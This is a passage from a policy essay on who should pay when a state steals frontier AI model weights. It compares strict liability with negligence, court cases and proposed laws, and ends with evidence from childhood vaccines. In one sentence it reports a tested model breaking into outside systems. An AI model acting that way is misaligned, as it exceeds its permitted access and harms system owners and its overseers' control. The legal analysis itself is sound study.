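These figures assume that the developer doesn't know whether anyone has already stolen the model. If it knew that no one had, it would face the full $4 billion charge for the second year and would delete the model after one year. If it knew that a state already had a copy, it would have little reason to give up the income, because deleting the model would not remove the state's copy.

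Deleting an old model also does little good if the developer keeps a more dangerous one on the same network. The charge is therefore highest for the model that would add most to the harm from a break-in, which is often the newest and most profitable.

### A single decision to train

Sometimes a developer faces only one decision, such as whether to begin a very expensive training run. Shavell's framework covers this case because it allows the level of activity to be zero. If a model is worth B to the developer, the developer trains it when B exceeds x* + p(x*)h under strict liability, or when B exceeds x* under negligence. With the original numbers, the rules lead to different decisions only if the model is worth between $0.2 billion and $4.4 billion.

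A developer whose only possible model is worth $12 billion trains it under either rule. Strict liability transfers an expected $4.2 billion to the victims but prevents no harm. Within the framework, that is the right result, because the model is worth far more than its full cost. A large residual risk therefore doesn't guarantee a large reduction in activity. Shavell acknowledges in his 2018 article that the danger remaining after reasonable care is only a rough guide to how much strict liability would reduce risk. The more profitable frontier models become, the less a given charge will discourage developers from training them.

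The cost of lawsuits makes this problem worse. Shavell (2008) says in an encyclopedia entry, *Liability for Accidents*, that it is undesirable for victims to sue if care has no effect on the probability of an accident, though under strict liability they will often sue anyway. He cites estimates that legal costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance can compensate people more cheaply, so he thinks the liability system has to be justified largely by the harm it prevents.

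That objection would defeat the argument for charging developers if liability could only change how much care they take. In the five-model example, liability also leads the developer to train only three models, a gain worth $4.8 billion. Expected damages on those three models are $12.6 billion. Even if legal costs did not affect which models the developer trained, they would cancel the gain if they exceeded about 38 cents per dollar of damages. A few very large claims might have much lower legal costs per dollar than the average, but if the developer would train the same models without liability, the lawsuits would add costs without preventing any harm.

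### The incentive to invent better security

So far the developer has had to choose from a fixed list of security measures, but over several years it could also pay for research into better ones. A risk curve that is flat today may become steep once somebody designs the right chips or finds a reliable way to detect tampering.

Suppose research could turn the weak version of top security into the version that cuts theft by states to 5%. Under strict liability, the developer's cost per model would fall from $4.4 billion to $3.2 billion. With three models, it would save $3.6 billion and would therefore be willing to spend up to that much on the research. Society would gain the same amount, so the developer has the right incentive.

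Under negligence, the same discovery would hurt the developer. Once courts knew that top security worked, they would require it, and the cost per model would rise from $0.2 billion to $2 billion. The developer would drop its least valuable model, and its profit would fall from $28 billion to $20 billion. Expected harm would fall from $21 billion to $4.8 billion, but this would benefit potential victims, who don't pay for the research.

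Courts could try to treat a failure to do research as negligence, but they would have to decide which discoveries a company should have pursued and what those discoveries would have cost. In his 2008 entry, Shavell names research and development as conduct that is hard to include in a negligence standard. Negligence gives a developer a reason to find cheaper ways of meeting the existing standard, but much less reason to find ways of exceeding it.

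The incentive under negligence also depends on how the standard of care responds to new technology. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, a study of two competing firms by Endres and Friehe, finds that the incentive varies with when policymakers set the rules, whether due care differs between firms, and whether precautions are durable. A developer that expects its own discovery to raise the standard has a reason to avoid making it. That reason is weaker if a rival is likely to make the discovery first and the standard will rise anyway.

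Economic models of self-driving cars give mixed support for strict liability. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models roads shared by human drivers and fully autonomous cars. It finds that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient investment in research than negligence does. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) uses figures for the US car market to model a single innovator that chooses how much to invest in safety and when to launch its cars. In this model, strict liability makes the cars safer in the long run but slows their adoption and reduces safety investment in the short run. Negligence encourages early investment without making the cars less safe in the long run.

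The timing matters for model weights too, because every year without better security leaves more models exposed. But the results for cars may not apply to AI, because a carmaker can design most of a car's safety itself, while a frontier developer needs help from chipmakers and probably governments to stop a top-tier state attacker.

An important difference between strict liability and a flat tax is that liability gives developers a reason to invent better precautions. In the example, a tax of $4.2 billion per model would reduce training as much as strict liability does, but a developer that found a way to stop state attackers would still owe all of it. Under strict liability, its expected charge would fall with the risk. Liability therefore acts as little more than a tax while the available precautions have little effect, but over a longer period it also rewards developers for finding better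 ones.

Training fewer models reduces this reward somewhat. The discovery saves the developer $1.2 billion per model, so the research is worth less to a company with three models than to one with five. But a charge high enough to stop all training can still leave a strong incentive to do the research. If a theft caused $60 billion of harm, a strictly liable developer would train none of the five models with its current security. With the improved version of top security, each model would cost it $5.6 billion, and it could train the two most valuable ones for a total profit of $8.8 billion. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $8.8 billion on the research.

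A discovery could also save rival developers money, but the company that paid for it would not count those savings unless it could charge for the technology. If it couldn't, developers would still do too little research under strict liability. They could reduce the problem by sharing the cost of work they all need, such as designing more secure chips.

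## Whether a court can fault the decision to train or keep a model

The comparison of negligence with strict liability has so far assumed that courts judge only how carefully a developer guards a model, not whether it should have trained or kept the model. If courts also judged that decision, negligence could slow training too. In the example with five possible models, a developer that expected courts to find it negligent for training the two least valuable ones would train only the other three, as it would under strict liability. But unlike under strict liability, it would owe victims nothing if a state stole one of those three.

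Two American legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, disagree about whether courts can do this.

### The dispute over what negligence reaches

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the benefits of an SUV over a lighter car justified the extra risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They will ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with such abilities when so little was known about making it safe.

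Weil goes further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and answers. He argues that a court deciding negligence examines marginal precautions, meaning the next thing the defendant could have done to lower the risk. If a model does harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". A company would then escape liability for doing something very dangerous, provided it was as careful as anyone could be.

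Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. One could describe such a release as too much activity or as a lack of care in developing and releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. He argues that even a court that preferred the first could find the developer negligent, because courts have long accepted that some activities are too dangerous to carry on at all.

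He cites two cases. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a suit over a diet drug, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a drug company's duty of care as a continuum, from warning of dangers to no longer selling the drug. A company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of an English ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

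Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts would treat AI developers as leniently as drivers. Social norms allow people to drive the scenic route to the shops, but no similar norm allows a company to release a system that may behave dangerously. Standard jury instructions are based on what a reasonably careful person would have done and omit the economists' distinction between care and activity. He thinks a developer that argued it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence. In the suits so far, which mostly concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users, developers have said they took reasonable precautions.

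The two cases show that a court may condemn an activity as a whole, but rarely will. The woman in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because balls left the ground so seldom that the House of Lords thought the club could reasonably ignore the risk. The test in *Lance* is whether a drug is too harmful for anybody, and a frontier model that millions of people find useful would not fail a test like that. The Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow but need not, notes that negligence claims aimed at a defendant's entire activity are uncommon. Under another of its comments, which Ramakrishnan cites, when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product is negligent, a court may consider the wider social effects and decide that the maker owed no duty.

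Ramakrishnan is therefore right about what courts can do, but Weil's view is probably closer to how they would usually rule. Their dispute is mainly about models that misbehave rather than theft, though, and a model stolen by a foreign service may do exactly what its new user wants.

### One decision, two descriptions

Ramakrishnan draws on Stephen Gilles's 1992 article *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* for the point that many risky decisions can be described as a matter of either activity or care. A motorist who takes a longer road past a school has driven more miles, which is activity, and has also chosen a worse route, which is a lack of care.

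Many decisions about securing model weights are both precautions and cuts in activity. An air gap is one example. Another is the draft SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data, which slows theft but may also rule out training one model at several sites.

In a lawsuit, the victims would choose how to describe what the company did wrong. Their lawyers would say that it left a two-terabyte file on a system with no limit on outgoing data, when a limit was available at a known price, rather than that it did too much AI research. The company would answer that the limit would have set its research back by months, and the court would weigh that delay as it weighs the burden of any precaution. Negligence law can therefore reduce an activity whenever a plaintiff can describe the reduction as a specific safeguard that the defendant left out.

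This approach works best for models a company no longer needs. If a developer stopped selling a model a year ago but left the weights on a connected server, the missing safeguard would be deleting them or moving them to an offline vault. Either step would cost little, and a jury could understand it without estimating the value of frontier AI. The approach works worst for the company's newest model, because the only sure way to stop a top-tier state attacker may be not to have the model, which no court can present as a small missing safeguard.

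### From releasing a model to holding one

Ramakrishnan's reply mostly concerns release, and a developer that loses a model to thieves may never have released it. But he also argues that the general duty of reasonable care covers storage. In his example, a developer protects a model badly, and an insider steals it and uses it to kill many people. Courts sometimes decline to impose a duty to guard against other people's crimes, but Ramakrishnan says they often impose one when a criminal has taken something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

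His main authority is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The family of one victim said that the government had been careless in guarding anthrax at an Army laboratory. The Supreme Court of Florida held that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty of care to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan also cites a rule from the Second Restatement that a crime does not end the defendant's responsibility if the risk of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. This helps with the problem of intervening causes, since a developer that guards its weights badly is careless because somebody might steal them.

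*Stevens* is good support for a duty to guard model weights, but little support for the claim that a developer was wrong to have them. The family complained about the laboratory's security and did not argue that the Army should have kept no anthrax. If a foreign agent had taken anthrax despite the best security anyone could provide, the family would also have had to argue that no one should hold anthrax that nobody can protect.

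Three things make that argument harder for a stored model than for a released one. A court can compare releasing a model with the obvious alternative of holding it back, but if the complaint is about having the model at all, the court has to weigh everything the model was good for, including internal research and benefits to people who never paid for it. Common practice also helps the defendant more, because every frontier developer keeps its own weights, and companies of all kinds keep valuable things that thieves want. Finally, the harm depends on two later decisions by a foreign government, first to steal the model and then to attack people with it.

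On Shavell's account, courts ignore a driver's activity level because they lack the information to judge it. A court could get more information about a frontier training run, which is a single, enormous decision with a budget, a schedule and internal revenue forecasts that the court can order the company to produce. But it would still need the probability that a state would steal the model and the size of the harm, and nothing like a drug's clinical trials exists to estimate them. In the five-model example, the fourth model is worth $3 billion and costs society $4.4 billion. If the developer persuaded the court that it was worth $4.5 billion, 50% more than its true value, the model would pass the court's test.

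A negligence rule that covered training would therefore work mainly in extreme cases, such as when a company trained a model to design weapons, had little lawful use for it, and knew that a state had already broken into its network. Most frontier models would present far less extreme cases.

### Carelessness that made no difference

A victim who sues in negligence must show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. Proof that a thief took the model and used it in the attack is not enough, because the developer can reply that a top-tier state attacker would have got in even with reasonable security.

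The earlier figures show how strong this reply could be. Standard security does nothing against states, so a developer with no security could say that its carelessness made no difference. Civil courts normally ask whether something was more likely than not a cause, so a missing safeguard passes this test only if it would have stopped more than half of the thefts. If a court required the weak version of top security, which lowers the chance of theft by states from 20% to 18%, and the developer did without it, the missing protection would have prevented only about one in ten of the thefts that occur, and the victims would lose. The better version, which lowers the chance to 5%, would have prevented three in four, so the victims would win.

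Ramakrishnan shows that courts often relax the proof of causation, especially when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a plaintiff can prove causation by showing that the defendant's act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that such an accident then happened. A jury could apply the same reasoning to a stolen model. But this mostly helps plaintiffs who lack evidence about what would otherwise have happened. It should help less against a developer that calls former intelligence officers to testify that the theft would have succeeded anyway.

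If security does little to stop state attackers, negligence law may therefore fail to make even a careless developer pay for a theft by a state. The developer in the example would still buy standard security, because otherwise it would have to pay for thefts by criminals.

The causation problem disappears if the fault lies in having the model, because without the model there would have been nothing to steal. It also disappears under strict liability, because victims do not have to prove fault. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) acknowledges as a limit of liability that developers may be unable to keep out a state's hackers even if they are liable. But by his own account of how liability affects activity, this limits only what liability can do for security, not its effect on training.

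### Why products liability does not apply

People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker or seller without proving carelessness. Some American courts have begun to apply product liability law to software, and in 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Most states have not settled whether this law covers software.

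Even where a model counts as a product, products liability would probably not help the victims of a theft. It covers harm from products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed, and as Ramakrishnan points out, a company that stores a model has done neither. In another of his examples, a developer hands a model to the government for secret safety testing without proper precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts it and uses it to kill people. Products liability again does not apply, because the developer has not sold the model, but negligence does.

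A model that the developer also offers to customers is a slightly harder case, because the victims could say it was on the market. But customers receive answers, not the weights, so the company never sold the copy that did the damage. The victims' real complaint would also be about how the company stored the model, while products liability is about how a product is designed, made and labelled. Courts have extended products liability to leases, but those are at least commercial transactions. Ramakrishnan thinks extending it to things a company merely keeps would be an aggressive change with awkward side effects.

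Under existing law, victims must therefore prove negligence unless a court or legislature adds frontier AI to the small category of activities that carry strict liability.

### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "one of common usage". The second condition excludes any common activity, however dangerous, whereas the Second Restatement listed common usage as only one of six factors for a court to weigh.

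Several writers think that AI meets the test. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI well because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Porcaro (2026) wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into outside systems. He argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting if developers cannot fully remove the danger to digital infrastructure. His version might hold the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable. After a theft, however, the foreign state would be both host and user, so victims would again have to seek damages from that state.

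The easiest part of the test to satisfy is the requirement that serious risk remain despite reasonable care. RAND's finding that no company could yet protect its weights against the most capable states is close to the same claim. The harm must be physical, as Porcaro concedes. Deaths and burst pipes in a nine-day power cut qualify, but stolen data and purely financial losses traditionally do not. A developer could also dispute that the risk is highly significant, since no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

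The thief's conduct is a greater obstacle to strict liability. The Restatement's test is whether danger remains when *all* the actors take reasonable care, and a government that steals a model and attacks a power grid is not taking reasonable care. Courts have reasoned similarly about guns, and have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable on the ground that the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale. Ramakrishnan also cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which the Supreme Court of North Carolina said that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime.

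Cases about explosives are more favourable to victims. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings for miles around. The Supreme Court of Alaska held that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable, despite the thieves' crime. A court's decision about stolen model weights would depend largely on whether it thought they were more like explosives or more like a gun. Explosives endanger the neighbours wherever they are stored, and the Alaskan thieves set them off on the spot. Weights harm nobody until someone runs the model, perhaps a year later and on another continent, which makes them more like a gun. But they could do far more damage than a gun, such as shutting down a region's electricity, and a gun is usually easier and cheaper to protect from thieves.

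### Whether frontier AI is too common

Courts have read "common" very broadly, so the second condition may be hard to meet even though only a handful of companies train models at the frontier. Shavell notes that an activity can count as common if a large fraction of people engage in it, as with driving, or if it is pervasive in the community even though a single company carries it on, as with electric wires and gas pipes. Courts have called operating a dam, storing petroleum, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks common, though some courts have disagreed about some of these.

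Much therefore depends on how a judge defines the activity. Keeping the weights of one of the world's most capable models is rare. Developing AI models is much more common, and AI services are now in most offices, as electric wires are. Ramakrishnan expects the condition to become harder to meet as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that within 18 months anyone would be able to download a Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of his company's latest system. If he was right, the loss of that system would also soon matter less, because a thief could get the same abilities for free, though the newest models would still be the rarest and the most worth stealing.

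Shavell thinks courts should drop the common-usage requirement. Strict liability is useful because it changes how the party that pays behaves, and that effect does not depend on how common the activity is. A blasting company compares the cost of better training with its expected damages, however many other blasting companies there are. The requirement also exempts the activities that do the most total harm, since people engage in them so often. Shavell found no equivalent in any other country he examined. He traces the rule to the advisers who drafted the First Restatement in 1938, and says they invented it rather than restating existing law.

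His argument is convincing as economics, and it fits frontier AI well, because a sixth developer does not make the first five safer. But dropping the requirement would not settle whether a developer should be liable for what a thief does. Shavell mentions an English case, *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), in which a malicious stranger flooded a building from an upstairs washroom. Although the court had no common-usage rule to apply, it refused to hold the manager strictly liable because an ordinary washroom is not very dangerous.

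An American court could put frontier models in the strict liability category, but only by taking several contestable steps, the least certain being the one from a model's danger to its theft. Ramakrishnan would prefer that courts not do this, partly because he thinks strict liability suppresses benefits that developers are not paid for and gives worse incentives to companies that a disaster would bankrupt. He also sees no clear boundary between abnormally dangerous abilities and ordinary ones. A model that can attack a power grid without help may belong in the category, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code does too. A developer that does not know whether its next model will be in the category cannot estimate the model's cost.

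### What legislatures could do, and have done

Legislatures can avoid these difficulties by declaring developers liable. The proposal that deals most directly with stolen models is in *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to the US Senate from the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. *AI Insight Forum* suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of exfiltrated models (those copied out without permission) and of models whose weights the developer has published, or creating a duty to keep weights secure.

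Arnold presented strict liability and a duty of security as alternative ways to encourage better security. Against a top-tier state attacker, though, only strict liability would slow training, because a duty of security works like negligence. Arnold also suggested softening strict liability by letting developers apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met set conditions. If the condition were good security, strict liability would in effect become a duty of security and would no longer slow training.

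He also warned that if the law made developers liable for the theft of their weights but not for publishing them, a developer could avoid liability by publishing. His first option therefore covers published weights too.

The most ambitious recent proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes catastrophic AI risk as the kind that the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", and victims could sue. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least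 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The nine-day power cut would qualify under the last of these. The bill never mentions theft, however, and can be read two ways. Victims would rely on the phrase "all catastrophic harm", and on a definition that covers any developer whose training of the model contributed to the abilities that did the damage. The developer would reply that the bill declares only the "development, training, and release" of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and that it did not release anything. It could also cite an exception for contributions too remote to be a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. The victims have the stronger textual argument, because the list includes training and the developer trained the model.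 But a court used to treating crimes by outsiders as a separate question might want clearer wording before making a company pay for a foreign government's act. A legislature that wanted to cover theft could add "storage" to the list and say that a thief's crime is no defence.

The bill may also create the side effect that Arnold warned about. It limits liability for published weights to reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release, but its general clause has neither limit. If that clause covers stolen models, a developer could face broader and longer-lasting liability for a model that a state stole than for one whose weights the developer published.

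Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358. It would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. A state that attacks a power grid with a stolen model intends the damage, so the bill would not help the victims.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, by contrast, would shield developers from liability. For the harms it covers, the shield would remove the incentive to train less. It would also weaken the incentive to guard against criminals.

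California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law makes developers pay the victims of a stolen model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but the Act sets no standard for how strong that protection must be. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act imposes similar duties. State officials enforce both laws, and victims cannot sue developers for violating them.

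The laws could still matter in an ordinary negligence suit. California's legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. If a company failed to follow its published description of its security, victims could use that failure as evidence that it was careless. If the company had followed the description and a state attacker had stolen the model anyway, the same document would help the defence.

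## How developers would respond to the charge

Suppose a legislature makes developers strictly liable for what a state does with a stolen model. Each developer then faces an expected charge, which is the probability that it will have to pay damages multiplied by the amount it would pay. The rule is meant to make developers reduce this charge by taking less risk. But they can also reduce it by publishing their models, moving their training or hiding a theft, which could leave the public worse off.

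### Decisions that reduce the charge

| Decision | Effect on a state's chance of theft | Effect on the harm if a theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Train fewer models | Little or none if they share a network | Lower only if the missing models would have added to the harm |
| Train less capable models | Lower if the state prefers another target | Lower |
| Wait for better security | Lower once the security exists | Often lower, because defenders have had longer to prepare |
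| Delete old weights | None while other models remain | Lower only if the old model could do something the others cannot |
| Keep fewer copies at fewer sites | Lower | None |
| Let fewer people reach the weights | Lower, mainly for theft through employees | None |

Training fewer models and deleting old weights give an intruder less to take, but they do not make the network harder to enter. Deleting an old model can still help if that model has an unusual ability. For example, if a developer trained an old model on detailed biological data but not its newer ones, deleting the old model removes a danger that the newer ones do not pose.

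A less capable model would do less damage in a thief's hands and may attract fewer attempts.

Waiting can make theft less likely and less harmful, but it is expensive. In the earlier five-model example, the improved version of top security lowers a model's total cost from $4.4 billion to $3.2 billion. The developer would postpone its $12 billion model only if the delay cost less than the $1.2 billion it would save, a tenth of the model's value. Security that good may be years away, and a frontier model would probably lose more than a tenth of its value in much less time.

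A model worth $4 billion is a better candidate for delay. Training it now would lose the developer $0.4 billion, while training it later would make $0.8 billion if the model kept its value. If its value fell by more than a fifth in the meantime, the developer would never train it.

Under a negligence rule, the developer has a reason to train and use its model before better security is available, because courts will require that expensive security once it exists.

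Keeping fewer copies reduces the chance of theft. If a model is stored at 20 sites, and a state has an independent 1.1% chance of getting into each one, the state has about a 20% chance of getting into at least one. With two sites, the chance is about 2%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a state that wanted the model would concentrate on the two remaining sites, and one flaw in software used at every site could let the attacker into all of them.

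Limiting how many employees can reach the weights helps for a similar reason, since a foreign service could recruit or blackmail any of them. Limiting which customers can use the model does much less, because customers receive answers, not weights. Using fewer sites and trusting fewer employees both reduce a developer's activity, since a developer with two sites can serve fewer customers and its research slows if most of its engineers cannot work with the weights.

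A developer can also lower its own charge by making a rival the better target. Suppose the leading developer has a model that would let a state do $20 billion of harm, and a rival has one that would let the state do $18 billion. The state tries to steal the better model and has a 20% chance of success, so the leader's expected charge is $4 billion. If the leader holds back enough to fall behind the rival, its charge drops to zero, but the state targets the rival instead and expected harm falls by only $0.4 billion, to $3.6 billion. Harm falls much further only if the rival is also liable and holds back too.

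### Publishing the weights

A developer liable only for theft could escape the charge by publishing the weights online. As Arnold told the US Senate, "what has been published openly can't be stolen".

A developer that publishes a model gives up exclusive control of it, so publishing is most tempting when exclusivity no longer earns much. Suppose the developer in the five-model example has already trained all five models, and each would be worth a fifth as much to it after publication, through paid support, hosting and goodwill. If the charge applies only to theft, the developer keeps the $12 billion and $8 billion models secret and publishes the other three. The $5 billion model, for instance, is worth $0.6 billion after security and damages if kept secret, and $1 billion if published.

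The developer publishes the two least valuable models, which makes them available to everyone, including the states that might have stolen them. It would have deleted both if publishing had not been an option.

A legislature can close this gap by also charging developers for publishing models, as the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does for harm within five years of release. But this could deter useful publication. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can attack computer systems, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers, and it also lets independent researchers study the model's safety. He adds that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attack and defence. Arnold suggested supporting open research through secure, subsidised platforms and limiting liability to the largest developers, which would spare small open-source projects.

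A developer that is liable for publishing a model may still expect to avoid paying. Developers can log how people use a model that runs on their own servers, but when someone carries out an attack with a published model, Ramakrishnan points out, the victims will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. This gives developers a reason to choose publication, the riskier form of release, under either liability rule. Negligence discourages that choice because a court might find it careless, but strict liability has no similar deterrent.

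### Moving training beyond the court's reach

An American developer would gain little by moving its data centres abroad if the law applied wherever the harm happened. The ARCH Act would apply when the victims live in the state that enacted it, when the harm happens there, or when people there could use the model, no matter where the developer trained it. A foreign subsidiary would not help either, because the bill also covers any company with day-to-day authority over the developer's training or release of models. The developer also could not use its terms of service to choose another country's law.

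In practice, victims can collect damages only if the developer has assets they can seize. A company with American data centres, bank accounts and customers has plenty, wherever it trains its models, but an independent foreign developer may have none. The bill exempts passive investors, so Americans could fund a foreign developer of this kind without becoming liable.

The larger risk is therefore that American developers cut back while foreign ones carry on. The attacking state could then steal from a developer in a country allied with the United States, or it may not need to steal at all if a developer in its own country has a model it can use.

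A theft can do more harm, and training less can do more good, when the attacker's own models are further behind American ones. If a state's own companies are nine months behind, a stolen model gives the state new abilities about nine months early. If the gap shrank to one month, the state would have much less reason to steal, the expected charge would fall, and American developers would train more.

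That adjustment is welcome if the gap closes for other reasons. If it closes because American developers slowed down, the public faces much the same attacks with nobody to sue, and loses whatever good the missing models would have done. But slower American training might also slow rivals that rely on distillation, since they would have less to copy.

### Concealing a theft

Much of the proof of a theft would come from the developer's own records, and the developer decides what to record.

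When security does little, a developer that cares only about money gains far more from hiding thefts than from preventing them. In the five-model example, the weak version of top security would cost an extra $1.8 billion per model and cut the expected charge by $0.4 billion. If poor records prevented victims from proving half of the thefts by states, the charge for those thefts would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion at hardly any cost.

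Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem in lawsuits over toxic chemicals and other dangerous products. A company that investigates its product's risks may create evidence that the product caused an injury and that the company knew it might. Evidence that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. Regulators can order tests or disclosure from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods. Ramakrishnan thinks frontier developers face too little regulation of this kind to offset the fear of lawsuits.

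Ramakrishnan calls strict liability at most a partial cure for a company's reluctance to create evidence of its own carelessness. Victims would no longer need that evidence, so the company would have less reason to avoid creating it. But evidence of bad conduct could still bring punitive damages and lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, since victims who have it don't also have to prove fault.

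For stolen weights, the effect of the liability rule depends on the type of record. Before a theft, a developer might commission an audit that finds a weakness in its security. Under negligence, that audit could become the victims' strongest evidence if the developer had not fixed the weakness in time. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay damages with or without the audit, so it has less to lose by looking for weaknesses.

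After a theft, the important records are those that show a large file leaving the network or that link an attack to a particular model. Under negligence, these records can help the developer show that a skilled intruder got past sound defences, but under strict liability they mostly help the victims. Good logs might also let the developer catch an intruder in the act, though this is less likely with top state intelligence services.

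Strict liability therefore gives developers more reason to look for weaknesses and less reason to look for thefts. That is probably a bad trade against a top-tier state attacker, because finding weaknesses does little to keep such an attacker out, while an undiscovered theft leaves everyone else unprepared. For example, if a power company knew that a foreign service had a particular model, it could arrange to test its own software with that model.

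Victims might also uncover less about a company's conduct if they did not have to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that investigations in negligence suits helped bring about car recalls. He doubts that the loss of information would be large for AI, because victims would still look for misconduct to support punitive damages. Families suing OpenAI over suicides, for example, have alleged that it rushed a chatbot to market and cut short its safety testing.

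*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful about records, arguing that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear security, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that documenting good governance can also make insurance and financing easier to get. But much of the legal benefit comes from showing due care, which is no defence under strict liability. Developers would still get easier insurance and some protection from punitive damages.

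A duty to report thefts would help somewhat. Arnold notes that companies in some fields already have to report security breaches. But a developer can report only the thefts it knows about, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason not to look for them.

### Evidence from childhood vaccines

For now, evidence on how companies respond to liability must come from other industries. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay that opposes strict liability for AI, lists things Americans lost after courts expanded liability in the 20th century. Vaccine makers left the market, cities cancelled recreation programmes and swimming pools lost their diving boards. The essay counts all this as failure, but someone who wants liability to reduce a dangerous activity would expect such losses. It is hard to know how many of them liability caused.

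Childhood vaccines are a useful case because careful manufacturing could not remove all the risk. The live polio vaccine could, very rarely, cause polio even when made correctly. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) explains that makers were normally not liable for such injuries if they made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warning.

Some courts went further. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a Texas girl developed polio after a public clinic vaccinated her. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, and experts testified that she had probably caught a naturally occurring strain. A federal appeals court still upheld the verdict against Wyeth, partly because the company had not made sure anyone warned her parents. According to the National Research Council, a sceptical reader might conclude from this case and a later one that vaccine makers were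 liable for all the harm their vaccines caused.

*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine (DTP) rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984. The average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986, only two makers of DTP remained, and only one each of the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

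Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Under the Act, injured people claim compensation from a federal programme and can sue the maker only in limited circumstances. A tax on each dose pays for the programme.

Kim and colleagues compared four vaccines that the Act covered with others that it did not cover, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the others. The increase was statistically significant only from 1989, the year after the programme began. They found no clear effect on prices or on the number of clinical trials.

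One company's prices suggest why the response took time. The drug-industry trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Lederle halved its liability surcharge on DTP to $2.62 a dose at the start of 1988. But the new tax added $4.56, so the combined charge rose from $5.24 to $7.18, and Lederle's prices rose by about 25%. The company said it would not lower prices until lawsuits declined. Pink Sheet later reported that new suits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and that by then the vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986, even with the tax.

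Vaccine makers had an interest in blaming lawsuits, and there is evidence for other causes. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) found that high fixed costs and competition over price and quality contributed to companies leaving American vaccine markets. The National Academies found that major drug companies generally devoted a declining share of their research spending to vaccines and related products during the 1970s and early 1980s, a decline that began before the surge in DTP suits.

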